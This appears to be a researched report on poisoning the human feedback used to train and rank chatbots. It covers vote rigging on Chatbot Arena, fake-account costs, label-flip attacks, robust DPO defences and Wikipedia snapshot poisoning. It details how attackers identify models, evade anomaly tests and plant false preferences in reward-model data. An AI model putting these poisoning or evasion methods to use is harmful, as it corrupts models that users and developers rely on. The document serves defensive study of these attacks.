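The rule also stops an attacker from building a reputation on hundreds of easy questions. If the prediction is already right, another correct rating barely improves it and so earns almost no reputation. Fake accounts that repeat the same correct rating also earn less as the prediction approaches that rating, and nothing once the two match.

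To provide these guarantees, the system largely ignores honest newcomers for their first few dozen ratings, and most chatbot users will never give that many. It also has to find out the right answer for each item. A film site can wait for the person's own opinion, but a chatbot company would know the answer only for the ratings it had audited, and the guarantee would not cover the others. Finally, the formula treats all errors of the same size as equally harmful, so an attacker could gain influence by improving predictions about pasta recipes and then use it to promote a false claim about a medicine.

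### Two years of good work at XZ Utils

The best-known example of someone exploiting trust they had built up involves XZ Utils, a set of open-source compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it largely alone for years. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements. In 2022 several other accounts, with almost no history elsewhere, complained about the slow pace of work and pressed Collin to share control. Many investigators suspect that these accounts were part of the same operation. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing official releases.

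In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let its owner take control of many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor at the end of March after noticing that logging in to a computer took about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached only test versions of the main Linux systems.

Until then, any score based on Jia Tan's record would have been high, and most of the work in it was real. A maintainer needs enough power to publish code that millions of computers will run, so one betrayal can be disastrous, but no chatbot user needs that kind of power over a model. If a company never gives a user's thousandth rating more weight than their tenth, a patient attacker gains much less by waiting.

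### Fake votes on Chatbot Arena

The best-studied target for fake votes on AI models is Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in May 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into a public ranking, which AI companies cite in their publicity.

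Someone who wants to promote one model has to work out which answers it wrote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked with Arena's staff to test how hard this is on an offline copy of the site. Asking a model who it is usually works, but Arena discards votes on conversations that mention a model's name. The researchers instead trained simple classifiers on the words in each model's answers. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers identified the target model with more than 95% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

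They then added simulated attackers to 1.67 million real votes. The attackers voted only when they thought they had found their target. These are some of the results:

| Model and starting place | Change | Fake votes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, 1st | Down to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| ChatGPT-4o, 1st | Down to 5th | 1,315 | 82,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th | Up to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
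| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th | Up to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Llama-13B, 129th | Up to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attackers needed far more prompts than votes because Arena picks the two models roughly at random, so the target model seldom appears. Even the largest attack in the table added less than 0.2% to the vote total. Close rankings are fragile even without an attacker. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes a study in which removing less than 0.3% of the ratings changed the top model on most platforms.

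Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts or votes, $m$ is how many the site allows per account, and the three costs are for one account, one action and the classifiers. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole account. On a site with no defences, one account is enough and each action costs almost nothing, so the attacker pays only for the classifiers. The researchers spent at most $440 collecting sample answers to train theirs.

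A site can raise the other costs by requiring logins, limiting how much each account can do and asking for a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots. It could also ignore any prompt someone has used before. The attacker would then need new classifiers for each prompt, at about $2.20 per prompt. By that estimate, the 206,000 prompts needed to move Claude from fifth to first would cost about $450,000.

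### Votes that help a model that isn't there

Later work suggests that this estimate is too high. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to tell 25 models apart. It identified the right model about 79% of the time on prompts not used in training, so an attacker could keep changing prompts without training a new classifier each time.

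They also found a more efficient way to vote. With more than 190 models on the site, a given model appears in only about 1% of contests, so an attacker who waits for it wastes the rest. But the Bradley-Terry formula fits all the scores together, so votes in other contests also affect its score. Suppose the attacker wants model T to overtake model R. When R meets another model, a vote against R lowers R's score. A vote for a model that T has often beaten raises that model's score, which makes T's wins over it count for more.

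Min and colleagues report that these strategies can raise a model's ranking with only hundreds of new votes, although most of their experiments used 20,000. With 20,000 votes, voting only on the target moved it up about four places on average, and voting on every contest moved it up about ten. Voting on every contest still moved the target up five or six places when it never appeared. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gains by about one place.

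These figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones. Min and colleagues count every contest as a vote, so their 20,000 votes are closer to 20,000 of Huang and Nasr's prompts. Many of Min and colleagues' tests also started with a model in about 92nd place, while the table above shows the top and bottom of the ranking.

One defence discards surprising votes. If past results give one model at least a 70% chance of beating another, the filter removes any vote for the underdog. In tests, attacks that voted on every contest still raised their target model six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under a much looser filter. The filter would also remove many honest votes, including 30% of them in a contest where the favourite's true chance of winning is 70%.

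### A test for unusual voters

Huang, Nasr and colleagues also designed a test that looks at all of a user's votes together. The site uses past data to estimate the probability that an honest user would cast each vote. It then calculates

$$T = -2\sum_i \ln P(\text{vote } i \mid \text{honest user})$$

which is larger for a more surprising set of votes. To decide how large is suspicious, the site simulates many honest users and calculates $T$ for each. It flags a real user if fewer than 1% of the simulated ones score at least as high.

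By design, the test also flags about 1% of honest users, which would be about 4,800 of the 477,322 people in the dataset. People in the dataset cast an average of 3.5 votes each, usually too few to show a pattern.

The test worked against attackers who voted at random whenever their target was absent, but attackers who instead voted in line with the public ranking easily avoided it. The researchers responded by publishing a ranking with random noise added, so that anyone who copied it would make unusual choices. More noise made attackers easier to catch but also put more models in the wrong place on the public leaderboard.

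Min and colleagues tried the test on one of their own attacks. When the attacker cast about a fifth of the votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. Another of their strategies was hard to detect even without these normal votes.

### Arena's defences since then

When Huang, Nasr and colleagues wrote their paper, Arena already used bot detection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. Arena told them it knew of no attempt to manipulate the real leaderboard.

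Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that Arena began removing votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns" in September 2025. In January 2026 it began applying its filters more consistently, with little effect on the rankings. In March 2026, after moving its video contests from the chat service Discord to its own site, Arena also stopped people from voting on videos that others had requested. This made it harder for a group to concentrate its votes on one video, although Arena didn't present the change as a security measure.

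Arena doesn't seem to cap the total number of votes per person, and its *FAQ* invites people to vote as often as they like. In the data from *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published when the site was called LMArena, one session contained 118 votes, and every vote in a session counted towards the scores.

The changelog lists no attacks between August 2025 and October 2026, but it mostly covers new models and changes of method, so an attack might not appear there. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), updated in April 2026, doesn't discuss fake votes, though an older version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, named Sybil attacks as a concern. In at least one public claim of success, a Reddit user said they had rigged votes with a script and made thousands of dollars by betting on the ranking. Arena replied that its protections would have filtered out such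 votes, and outsiders can't tell who was right.

People can still bet on the ranking. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a market on the betting site Polymarket that pays out on which company leads Arena's text ranking at noon, New York time, on 31 December 2026. Someone who had bet on the result could profit from fake votes that survived only until then. Castle sells protection against bots, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but its example of a similar case is plausible. In June 2026 a song briefly reached the top of Spotify's daily US chart, and the betting site Kalshi paid out on the result. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 artificial streams, and the song fell to fourth. There is no evidence that the singer was involved, and no public proof that a bettor was responsible.

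Arena should therefore be slow to punish a developer whose model receives fake votes. Bursztein gives similar advice based on experience at Google, where attackers often boosted innocent people's content to disguise their activity or get those people penalised.

### From a leaderboard to training data

Arena exists to rank models, but under its April 2026 policy it also shares conversation data with companies that test unreleased models, to help them improve their models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, another version of the policy, has the same clause. Under an older policy, LMArena promised developers samples of up to 20% of the votes. Fake votes could therefore reach a model's training data, but it is unclear how often they would, because none of these documents describes how developers use the data. Arena says companies test many versions of a model to find the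 best one before release, so votes also influence models indirectly.

If a developer trained a reward model on fake votes meant to promote one model, the reward model would learn to prefer that model's style, whether or not its answers were better. An attacker who wanted to spread a false claim about a particular subject could ignore the models' names and vote for whichever answer contained the claim.

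A chatbot's own rating buttons are easier to attack than Arena in one way, because the user already knows which company's model wrote the answer. But the attacker gets much less information about whether the attack is working, because the company can keep its reward model private, while Arena publishes its ranking.

### What a limit per person costs the attacker

To stop a small group from supplying much of the training data, Bursztein recommends that developers limit how many examples each user can contribute, or give each further example less weight. If an attacker needs $n$ poisoned examples, the cap is $m$ per account and an account costs $c$, the accounts cost

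$$\left\lceil \frac{n}{m} \right\rceil \times c$$

Experimenters have changed models with a few hundred poisoned examples, so 500 is a reasonable target for the sum. For the price, the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what sellers charge to verify a fake account by text message. In the year to July 2025 the average was about $0.10 with a British phone number, $0.26 with an American one and $4.93 with a Japanese one. The accounts for 500 poisoned examples would then cost:

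| Cap per account | Accounts needed | British numbers | American numbers | Japanese numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 examples | 10 | $1 | $3 | $49 |
| 10 examples | 50 | $5 | $13 | $247 |
| 1 example | 500 | $50 | $130 | $2,465 |

At these prices, a cap alone will not deter anyone with a commercial or political motive. To make the attack cost $100,000 with a cap of ten, the company would have to raise the price of an account to $2,000.

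A cap is more useful alongside other defences because it forces the attacker to leave more evidence. Five hundred new accounts that each rate one answer about the same company are easier to notice than ten accounts that each rate fifty. If the developer catches 80% of the new accounts, the attacker needs 2,500 to get 500 examples through. Those would still cost only $650 with American phone numbers, but so many new accounts rating answers on one subject would be hard to hide.

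The cap also has to hold over time. If an account can contribute ten examples a month, an attacker with ten accounts can submit all 500 in five months, for $2.60 in American phone checks. A lifetime limit prevents this but discards most of the feedback from loyal users. A programmer using a coding assistant that learns from accepted edits might reach the limit on the first day.

Giving each additional example from a user less weight is a gentler way to limit their influence. Suppose a user's second example counts for half as much as the first, the third for a third as much, and so on. A hundred examples from one person then count as about 5.2 full examples. An attacker seeking the effect of 500 full examples would need 97 accounts with 100 examples each. A company could also apply the limit separately to each subject, which would restrict someone who only rates answers about one brand without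 affecting someone who asks about many subjects.

Another option is to apply one cap to all accounts that share a device, payment card or internet address. This raises the attacker's costs, but students at one university or customers of one mobile network may also share an address. Bursztein warns that attackers can also get around such limits by using other people's hacked computers.

### Making accounts more expensive

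Huang, Nasr and colleagues call logins the most effective way to raise the price of an account. Logging in through an existing email or social media account adds little burden for honest people, who already have one, but attackers can buy those accounts. Requiring a login may also change who gives feedback and what they ask about, since some people will discuss an illness or a legal problem only if they are anonymous.

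A phone check is somewhat stronger. For *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts from underground sellers. The sellers relied heavily on free internet phone numbers, and account prices fell by 30% to 40% until Google began to penalise the phone companies whose numbers were abused most. A chatbot company could do the same, or give less weight to feedback from users whose numbers come from countries where verification is cheap. But that would also reduce the influence of honest users in those countries, and many people share a phone or don't have one. A phone number also lets a company connect someone's conversations with their activity elsewhere.

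Requiring payment raises the price of fake accounts much further. If only subscribers' ratings counted and a subscription cost $20 a month, 50 accounts would cost $1,000 a month. This could deter pranksters, though perhaps not a company that expected a chatbot's recommendation to bring in far more. Criminals can also use stolen cards or take over real customers' accounts, as Bursztein reports people did in 2017 to get free computing from Google's cloud. A hijacked account is particularly useful to a poisoner because its history is genuine. Restricting feedback to subscribers would also tune the model to the tastes of people who can afford a subscription.

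The strictest option is proof of personhood, which aims to give each person exactly one credential. Getting one might require a government identity document or a body scan. The company behind World, formerly Worldcoin, photographs people's irises. Authorities in several countries, including Kenya and Spain, have suspended its scanning over privacy concerns. People can also sell their credentials. TechCrunch reported in 2023 that buyers in China could get one for about $30, so 50 accounts would cost $1,500.

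*Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, describes a way for people to prove to a website that they are real without revealing who they are. A trusted issuer first checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The person can then use cryptography to prove this to websites. Each website sees a different pseudonym for the same person, so websites can't use the pseudonyms to combine their records. The pseudonym stays the same whenever the person returns to a website, so a chatbot company could limit each person to ten ratings. People who lack the right documents or don't trust any issuer would still be left out, and the issuer would become an attractive target for hackers and governments.

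### Plausible users at a lower price

An account that has just passed a phone check still looks new. To make it look like an ordinary user's, an attacker has to give it a history, which used to take human work. Suppose a convincing history consists of 100 conversations over several months. At three minutes each, they take five hours, so a worker paid $5 an hour would add $25 to the price of each account. Fifty accounts with American phone numbers would then cost $1,263, or $63 if an AI agent can hold the same conversations for a cent each.

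The attacker can also prepare the accounts long before deciding how to use them. Castle expects people who bet on online rankings to keep pools of aged accounts on several platforms and activate them when a suitable market appears. This would spread the cost of the accounts over many attacks. It also weakens one of the better signs of a fake account, that it is only a few days old.

Companies can look for signs of automation, but one agent in Zhang and colleagues' study evaded every test. Proof of personhood would limit how many agents an attacker could run, but Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede that a rich attacker could hire many real users and avoid detection. Paying 500 people $5 each to rate one answer would cost $2,500, and all of them would pass an identity check. However, the attacker would have to tell them all how to vote, and any of them could report the scheme.

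## Training methods that tolerate false preferences

An attacker who pays real people to vote, or keeps a stock of aged accounts, will probably get some false ratings past any check on contributors. Some researchers therefore change the training so that a limited amount of false data does limited harm. Most of their methods assume the false records are scattered through the data, an assumption that fits careless feedback better than poisoning.

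### What a model learns from one comparison

Much of this work uses DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of responses. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training. For each pair, the software calculates how far training has favoured the preferred response over the rejected one:

$$m = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(\text{preferred})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{preferred})} - \ln\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right]$$

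Here $\pi$ is the probability that the current model would write a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy's probability, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the copy. The margin $m$ then goes into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the gap between two scores. This gives the loss, the number that training tries to make small:

$$L(\text{preferred}, \text{rejected}) = -\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

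The loss is 0.69 at the start, when the margin is zero. It falls to 0.13 if the margin reaches 2 and rises to 2.13 if the margin is −2. Training therefore pushes every margin up, so a flipped comparison pushes the model towards the worse response.

### A correction for random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every record has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being flipped, independently of the others. The developer knows $\varepsilon$, and it is below one half. They replace the usual loss with

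$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{preferred}, \text{rejected}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{rejected}, \text{preferred})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose 20% of records are flipped and the model has a margin of 2 in favour of the response that people really preferred. The loss should be 0.13. Without the correction, the flipped records raise the average to 0.53. The corrected loss is −0.54 on a record with the right label and 2.79 on a flipped one, and the average is

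$$0.8 \times (-0.54) + 0.2 \times 2.79 = 0.13$$

The correction can also be understood as adjusting a vote count. If a share $q$ of the records favours response A, the corrected loss is smallest when the model predicts that a share

$$\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

of people prefer A. If 90% of people prefer A but 20% of the records are flipped, A gets 74% of the recorded votes. The formula turns this back into 90%.

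The correction also magnifies chance variation, so the developer needs more data. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of comparisons are flipped, matching the accuracy of clean data takes roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons, which is 1.6 times as many with 10% flipped and 25 times with 40%.

In one test, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, an old OpenAI model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They flipped 40% of the 10,000 comparisons at random, rather than selecting them as an attacker might. A separate classifier scored the results. Plain DPO scored 0.88, while the corrected version scored 0.99, the same as training on clean data. Applying the correction to a reward model raised the final score from 0.78 to 0.94.

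### A low overall rate can hide a high local one

Suppose an attacker flips 100 of 10,000 comparisons, all of them among the 120 on one subject. The overall flip rate is 1%, but the rate on that subject is 83%.

If every honest rater prefers the true answer, it gets 20 of the 120 recorded votes, or 16.7%. With $\varepsilon$ set to 0.01, the correction lowers this to 16.0%, slightly worse than no correction. The formula assumes that errors have pulled the vote towards 50%, so it moves the vote away from 50%, which here is the direction the attacker wants.

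A larger $\varepsilon$ does more harm. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the true answer's share falls to 8.3%. Above 0.167, the formula gives a negative share, which no model can match, so training keeps pushing the model towards the false answer for as long as training runs.

The formula would recover the truth if the developer set $\varepsilon$ to 0.83 for this subject only. But the developer would have to know that most of the votes on it were false, and can't learn that from the votes alone.

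A local correction is more realistic on a busier subject. If the attacker's 100 flips were among 400 comparisons, the true answer would still have 75% of the votes, and a developer who could estimate the local rate could undo the damage. (The example treats comparisons on one subject as votes on one question. A real model generalises between similar pairs, so honest ratings on neighbouring subjects might help a little.)

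### Dropping the comparisons that fit worst

A developer can instead let the data suggest which records are false. Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume that a share $\varepsilon$ of the data is corrupt, whether by accident or through an attack. Their method looks for the reward model and the set of comparisons, $S$, that fit each other best, where $S$ must contain a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the data:

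$$\max_{\theta}\ \max_{|S|=(1-\varepsilon)N}\ \sum_{n\in S}\ln P_\theta(\text{choice } n)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the reward model's weights and $N$ for the number of comparisons. The method ignores the comparisons outside $S$. It then trains the main model cautiously, allowing for remaining uncertainty about the rewards.

The result is a mathematical guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows the method. It requires coverage, meaning that the clean data must contain enough information about every behaviour that matters. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* extends this kind of theory to several agents with separate preferences, and also assumes coverage.

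Targeted poisoning works best where coverage is poor. In the example above, a model trained on all the data would learn the false answer from the 100 flipped comparisons, and the 20 honest ones would then fit badly. A developer who dropped the worst-fitting 1% of the data could easily drop all 20.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats false labels as rare outliers. Its method gives each comparison its own adjustment, which can account for a surprising label, and penalizes the adjustments so that most stay at zero. The method is meant for mistakes by annotators, such as those caused by personal bias, ambiguity or lack of training.

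*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to comparisons with a high loss. At a common setting, a comparison's weight is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, so a comparison with a margin of 2 counts about seven times as much as one with a margin of −2. Once training has made a model more likely to repeat a false claim, this weighting gives more influence to the votes that support the claim.

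A model that selects its own training data tends to reinforce its own mistakes. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), two reward models filter each other's data instead. With 40% noise in the preferences, this improved results on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 9.94 points. The two models can catch errors that only one of them has learned, but they are less likely to help when both have learned the same error from the same 100 false votes.

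*COBRA* sorts sources of feedback into a trusted and a suspicious group, using sources already known to be reliable as a reference. It gives the trusted group more influence when its members agree. When the feedback becomes unstable, it follows whichever group's feedback varies less. This rule looks risky, because feedback from accounts that all cast the same false vote hardly varies.

COBRA's demonstration reports 73% accuracy with corrupted feedback, compared with 48% for unprotected training. It also reports a 30% improvement on conversational tasks. The largest model had 1.5 billion weights. The demonstration doesn't specify the share of false feedback or whether the attacker knew about the defence, so it is hard to judge how demanding the test was.

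### Limiting the harm of any possible flip

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) offers the most direct defense against deliberately flipped labels. Its method calculates how much harm each comparison could do if its label were false and removes those that could do the most, without trying to identify which labels are false.

This is possible in the simplified model that the same team used to design attacks, because flipping a comparison there changes the training push by a fixed amount,

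$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert v_i \rVert$$

where $v_i$ is the difference between the two responses' features and $\lVert v_i \rVert$ is its length. The amount is the same whichever response the record names as the winner, so an attacker can't hide a comparison by flipping it. The method, Trim-K, drops the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores. A softer version keeps them with reduced weight.

Yang and colleagues prove that if the attacker has flipped at most $K$ labels, the push on the model differs from the push of full, clean data by no more than

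$$\frac{K\delta + S_K}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

Here $S_K$ is the total of the $K$ highest scores, and $\delta$ is the highest score left after trimming. The first part accounts for honest data lost to trimming, and the second for flips that survive it. Under further assumptions, including that training stays within a limited distance of its starting point, this also limits how far the finished model can move. The guarantee holds for every choice of flips, including those made by an attacker who knows the defence.

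The guarantee alone doesn't justify trimming, because even with no defence, $K$ flips can change the push by at most $S_K/N$, which never exceeds the bound above. Trimming helps if the discarded comparisons mostly repeat information in the others, because losing them then does far less harm than the bound allows.

To test this, the researchers trained a simple model on 160,000 preferences between Reddit answers, with 48,000 labels (30%) flipped. They call this a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. They flipped labels at random, flipped those with the highest scores, or used the attack that Yang and colleagues had published earlier, which chooses which labels to flip to steer the model towards a chosen target. The table shows how much each model's choices among 100 candidate answers differed from those of a model trained on clean data with plain DPO, where zero means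 no difference. An "anchor" is a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Training method | No flips | Random flips | Highest-score flips | Steered flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Correction for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with anchor | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
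| Trim-K with anchor | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Chowdhury and colleagues' correction was easily the best method for random flips but the worst for steered ones. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.3, it makes each comparison affect the model 2.5 times as much at the start of training. The effects of random flips largely cancel out, but steered flips move the model in a coordinated direction, so the correction strengthens the attack.

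Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons Trim-K removes. Against the steered attack, it did worse than no defence because it removed only 42% of the flipped comparisons and also discarded many honest ones. Adding the anchor helped much more, and trimming then reduced the remaining distance by another 9%.

WDPO, a method designed for populations whose preferences change, gave the best result against the steered attack. The WDPO-trained model's distance from the clean model hardly varied between columns and was almost as large with no attack. WDPO and the anchor seem to protect the model largely by making it learn less from everyone's feedback.

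The anchored methods are a poor choice when attacks are small. In further tests on three datasets, with 6,000 comparisons each, they beat plain DPO when the attacker flipped 20% or 30% of the labels. When the attacker flipped 5%, they ended up about twice as far from the clean model as plain DPO did, or more. Attackers would probably poison 1% or less of a chatbot's feedback.

The tests also had a different kind of target from Hillel and colleagues' experiments. The steered attack tried to reverse everything the model had learned. The distance in the table is an average over many prompts, so an attack that changed the answers on one rare subject would barely affect it. The guarantee has the same limitation, since a small overall change to the model can still completely reverse its answers on one subject.

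A developer must also choose $K$ without knowing how many labels are false. If $K$ is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, the method discards honest data. Dropping 30% of a clean dataset moved the model by 0.018 on the table's scale. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, the anchored versions beat plain DPO for every assumed rate from 0% to 32%. But the researchers picked the best value by comparing the results with a model trained on clean data, which a real developer wouldn't have.

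The guarantee covers attackers who know the defence, but the experiments didn't test attacks designed to evade it. The theory also fixes the set of comparisons and lets the attacker change only the labels, whereas an ordinary chatbot user chooses the prompts. A malicious user could add honest ratings on pairs of very different responses, and Trim-K might discard those and keep the false ones.

The largest remaining gap is between the simplified model and a real language model, where the effect of a flip changes during training. Yang and colleagues tested a tiny neural network with 30% of labels flipped. Trim-K with an anchor reduced the distance from 0.213 to 0.115, and recalculating the scores every 500 steps reduced it to 0.106. They have no guarantee for this case.

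These methods also train on a stored dataset. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) study a model that keeps learning as feedback arrives, which is closer to Cursor's five-hour loop. They show that false preferences can mislead existing algorithms of this kind by hiding which behaviour people value, and propose a defence with its own guarantees.

### Looking inside the reward model

A vote on a rare subject may still conflict with something the reward model learned elsewhere. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) look for such conflicts in the model's internal activity. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights on about 102,000 safety-related comparisons. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise,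 such as discriminatory content.

For each of the 16,384 features, they compared its total activity in preferred responses, $h^+$, with its total in rejected ones, $h^-$:

$$\frac{h^+ - h^-}{h^+ + h^- + C}$$

The constant $C$ is the average total activity of a feature, and it stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate how relevant the highest-scoring features were to safety, and kept 32 that got the top rating. On a sample of 500 features, its ratings exactly matched human ratings more than 80% of the time.

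The software then scores each response for safety by adding up the activity of its "safe" features, subtracting that of its "unsafe" ones and dividing by the response's length. A comparison's safety score is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. If someone has marked a dangerous answer as better than a refusal, the comparison's score should be very low, even if nobody else has rated that prompt.

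Shi and colleagues used the scores for both attack and defence. Flipping a small number of the highest-scoring comparisons made a new reward model much worse at judging safety, with little effect on its scores for ordinary chat. Discarding the lowest-scoring comparisons made a new model better at judging safety. The defence test cleaned up doubtful labels already in public datasets, so it doesn't show how well the method would find deliberate flips or cope with an attacker trying to evade it.

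The method suits subjects where the developer can say which features are good. A developer has no general reason to prefer a response that recommends one brand of running shoe over a response that recommends another. The developer could still look for features that are suspiciously common in preferred responses, such as one that becomes active when a particular brand appears, but the constant $C$ would hide many of these. Suppose a brand's feature has a total activity of 100 in preferred responses and 20 in rejected ones. Its score would be 0.67 without the constant, but only 0.07 if the average feature's total were 1,000. To find attacks on rare subjects, a developer would need a smaller constant, which would produce more false alarms to sort through.

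### What account identity adds

Apart from COBRA, all these methods treat each comparison separately, without using the rater's identity. Poisoned ratings tend to come in groups from the same accounts. If each record had an independent 1% chance of being flipped, the chance that all ten of one account's ratings were flipped would be one in a hundred billion billion. Random errors therefore can't explain an account with ten false ratings, but this pattern is lost when a developer removes the account names before training.

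Limiting each account to one vote on a subject can also turn a false majority back into a minority. Suppose the attacker casts 100 votes from ten accounts, while 20 people cast one honest vote each. Under the limit, the false share falls from 83% to 33%. Because the honest answer now has a majority, a correction with the right local rate could recover the full result. The attacker would need at least 21 accounts to win, which would cost about $5 at the American phone-verification prices in the previous section.

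A developer could also divide the accounts among several reward models and accept the majority's judgement. With 11 models, an attacker with five accounts could corrupt at most five models, one short of a majority. This protection weakens quickly as the attacker adds accounts, since ten accounts assigned at random would reach nearly seven models on average. Each model would also learn from only one-eleventh of the honest ratings, which on a rare subject might come from just two people.

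Some preference-tuning methods already take into account who gave each rating. The methods in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* and in work by Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues estimate how much to trust each person, and user-level filters discard everything from an account with a bad record. All of them need several ratings from each account. If an attacker casts the 100 votes from 100 different accounts, each account has only one rating, and the developer again sees what looks like 100 people disagreeing with 20.

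## Checks before release and repair afterwards

A developer who can't tell 100 false votes from 100 sincere ones will sometimes train on the false ones. Testing the new model before release, or repairing it once someone finds the fault, may still limit the harm. Wikipedia relies heavily on repair, because an editor can revert vandalism in seconds without changing any other article.

A rating has no such separate place in a model. Each training step changes the weights slightly in response to a batch of examples:

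$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g(w_t, B_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of all the weights before the step, $B_t$ is the batch, $g$ is the change that the batch calls for and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Deleting a false rating from the company's database after this step doesn't change the weights. Subtracting the change it caused doesn't exactly undo its effect either, because every later step started from weights that the false rating had already shifted. To remove its influence completely, the company has to return to a checkpoint saved before the rating arrived. It can then use that checkpoint as it is, or retrain it on the later data without the false rating.

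### Holding edits until someone checks them

Some Wikipedias also check doubtful edits before readers see them. In January 2009 vandals changed the articles on two living US senators, Robert Byrd and Edward Kennedy, to say that they had died. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, then urged the English edition to adopt a system called flagged revisions, which publishes trusted users' edits at once but holds edits by newcomers and unregistered users until a trusted volunteer has checked them. In the meantime, readers see the last approved version. German Wikipedia automatically trusts registered editors who have made at least 300 edits and written at least 30 comments explaining them. The English edition settled on a similar system called pending changes, which it uses on a much smaller scale.

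Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, compared 17 Wikipedias in the year before and the year after the sites introduced flagged revisions. The monthly number of unregistered users' edits that readers could see and that someone later reverted fell by 1.78 standard deviations (a measure of how much the number normally varied on each site), a very large drop. The system hid bad edits but didn't clearly discourage people from making them, since the share of edits that volunteers rejected hardly changed.

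The system drove away few contributors. Unregistered users made about 0.63 standard deviations fewer edits. Newly registered editors whose first edits were rejected had about a 67% chance of returning within 60 days, and the system reduced this by about 2%. Tran and colleagues found no clear effect on most other outcomes, although they could easily have missed changes smaller than 0.4 standard deviations.

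The larger burden is on volunteers' time. When they wrote, German Wikipedia had 19,994 users who could approve edits, and the median wait for an unregistered user's edit was two hours. Russian Wikipedia had 2,422 such users and a median wait of more than 13 days. German Wikipedia's page review statistics (2024) give a median of 29 minutes that June but an average of almost 27 hours, because one edit in 20 waited more than three and a half days. The Wikimedia Foundation has allowed no new Wikipedias to adopt the system since April 2017, citing technical problems and the staff time it requires.

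A chatbot company could hold ratings from new accounts in the same way. The delay probably wouldn't put people off, because users can't see when the company uses their ratings. But the company has no large group of volunteers to check the ratings, so holding them helps only if the company learns something in the meantime, for example that an account is a bot or that 50 others cast the same vote a day later.

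### Reverts that come too late for a snapshot

According to the caveats for Wikipedia's pending changes system, it does not protect search engines, because the interface they use always supplies the newest version of a page, approved or not. AI developers who copy Wikipedia face a similar problem because they often train on official snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. A false statement on a page when the snapshot is made stays in the copy even if an editor removes it from the site a minute later.

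*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether someone could exploit this deliberately. The English snapshots started on fixed dates and went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when each article would be copied. About 32% of reverts took more than an hour. The researchers made no false edits, but calculated from past records that well-timed ones could have got into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. For other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

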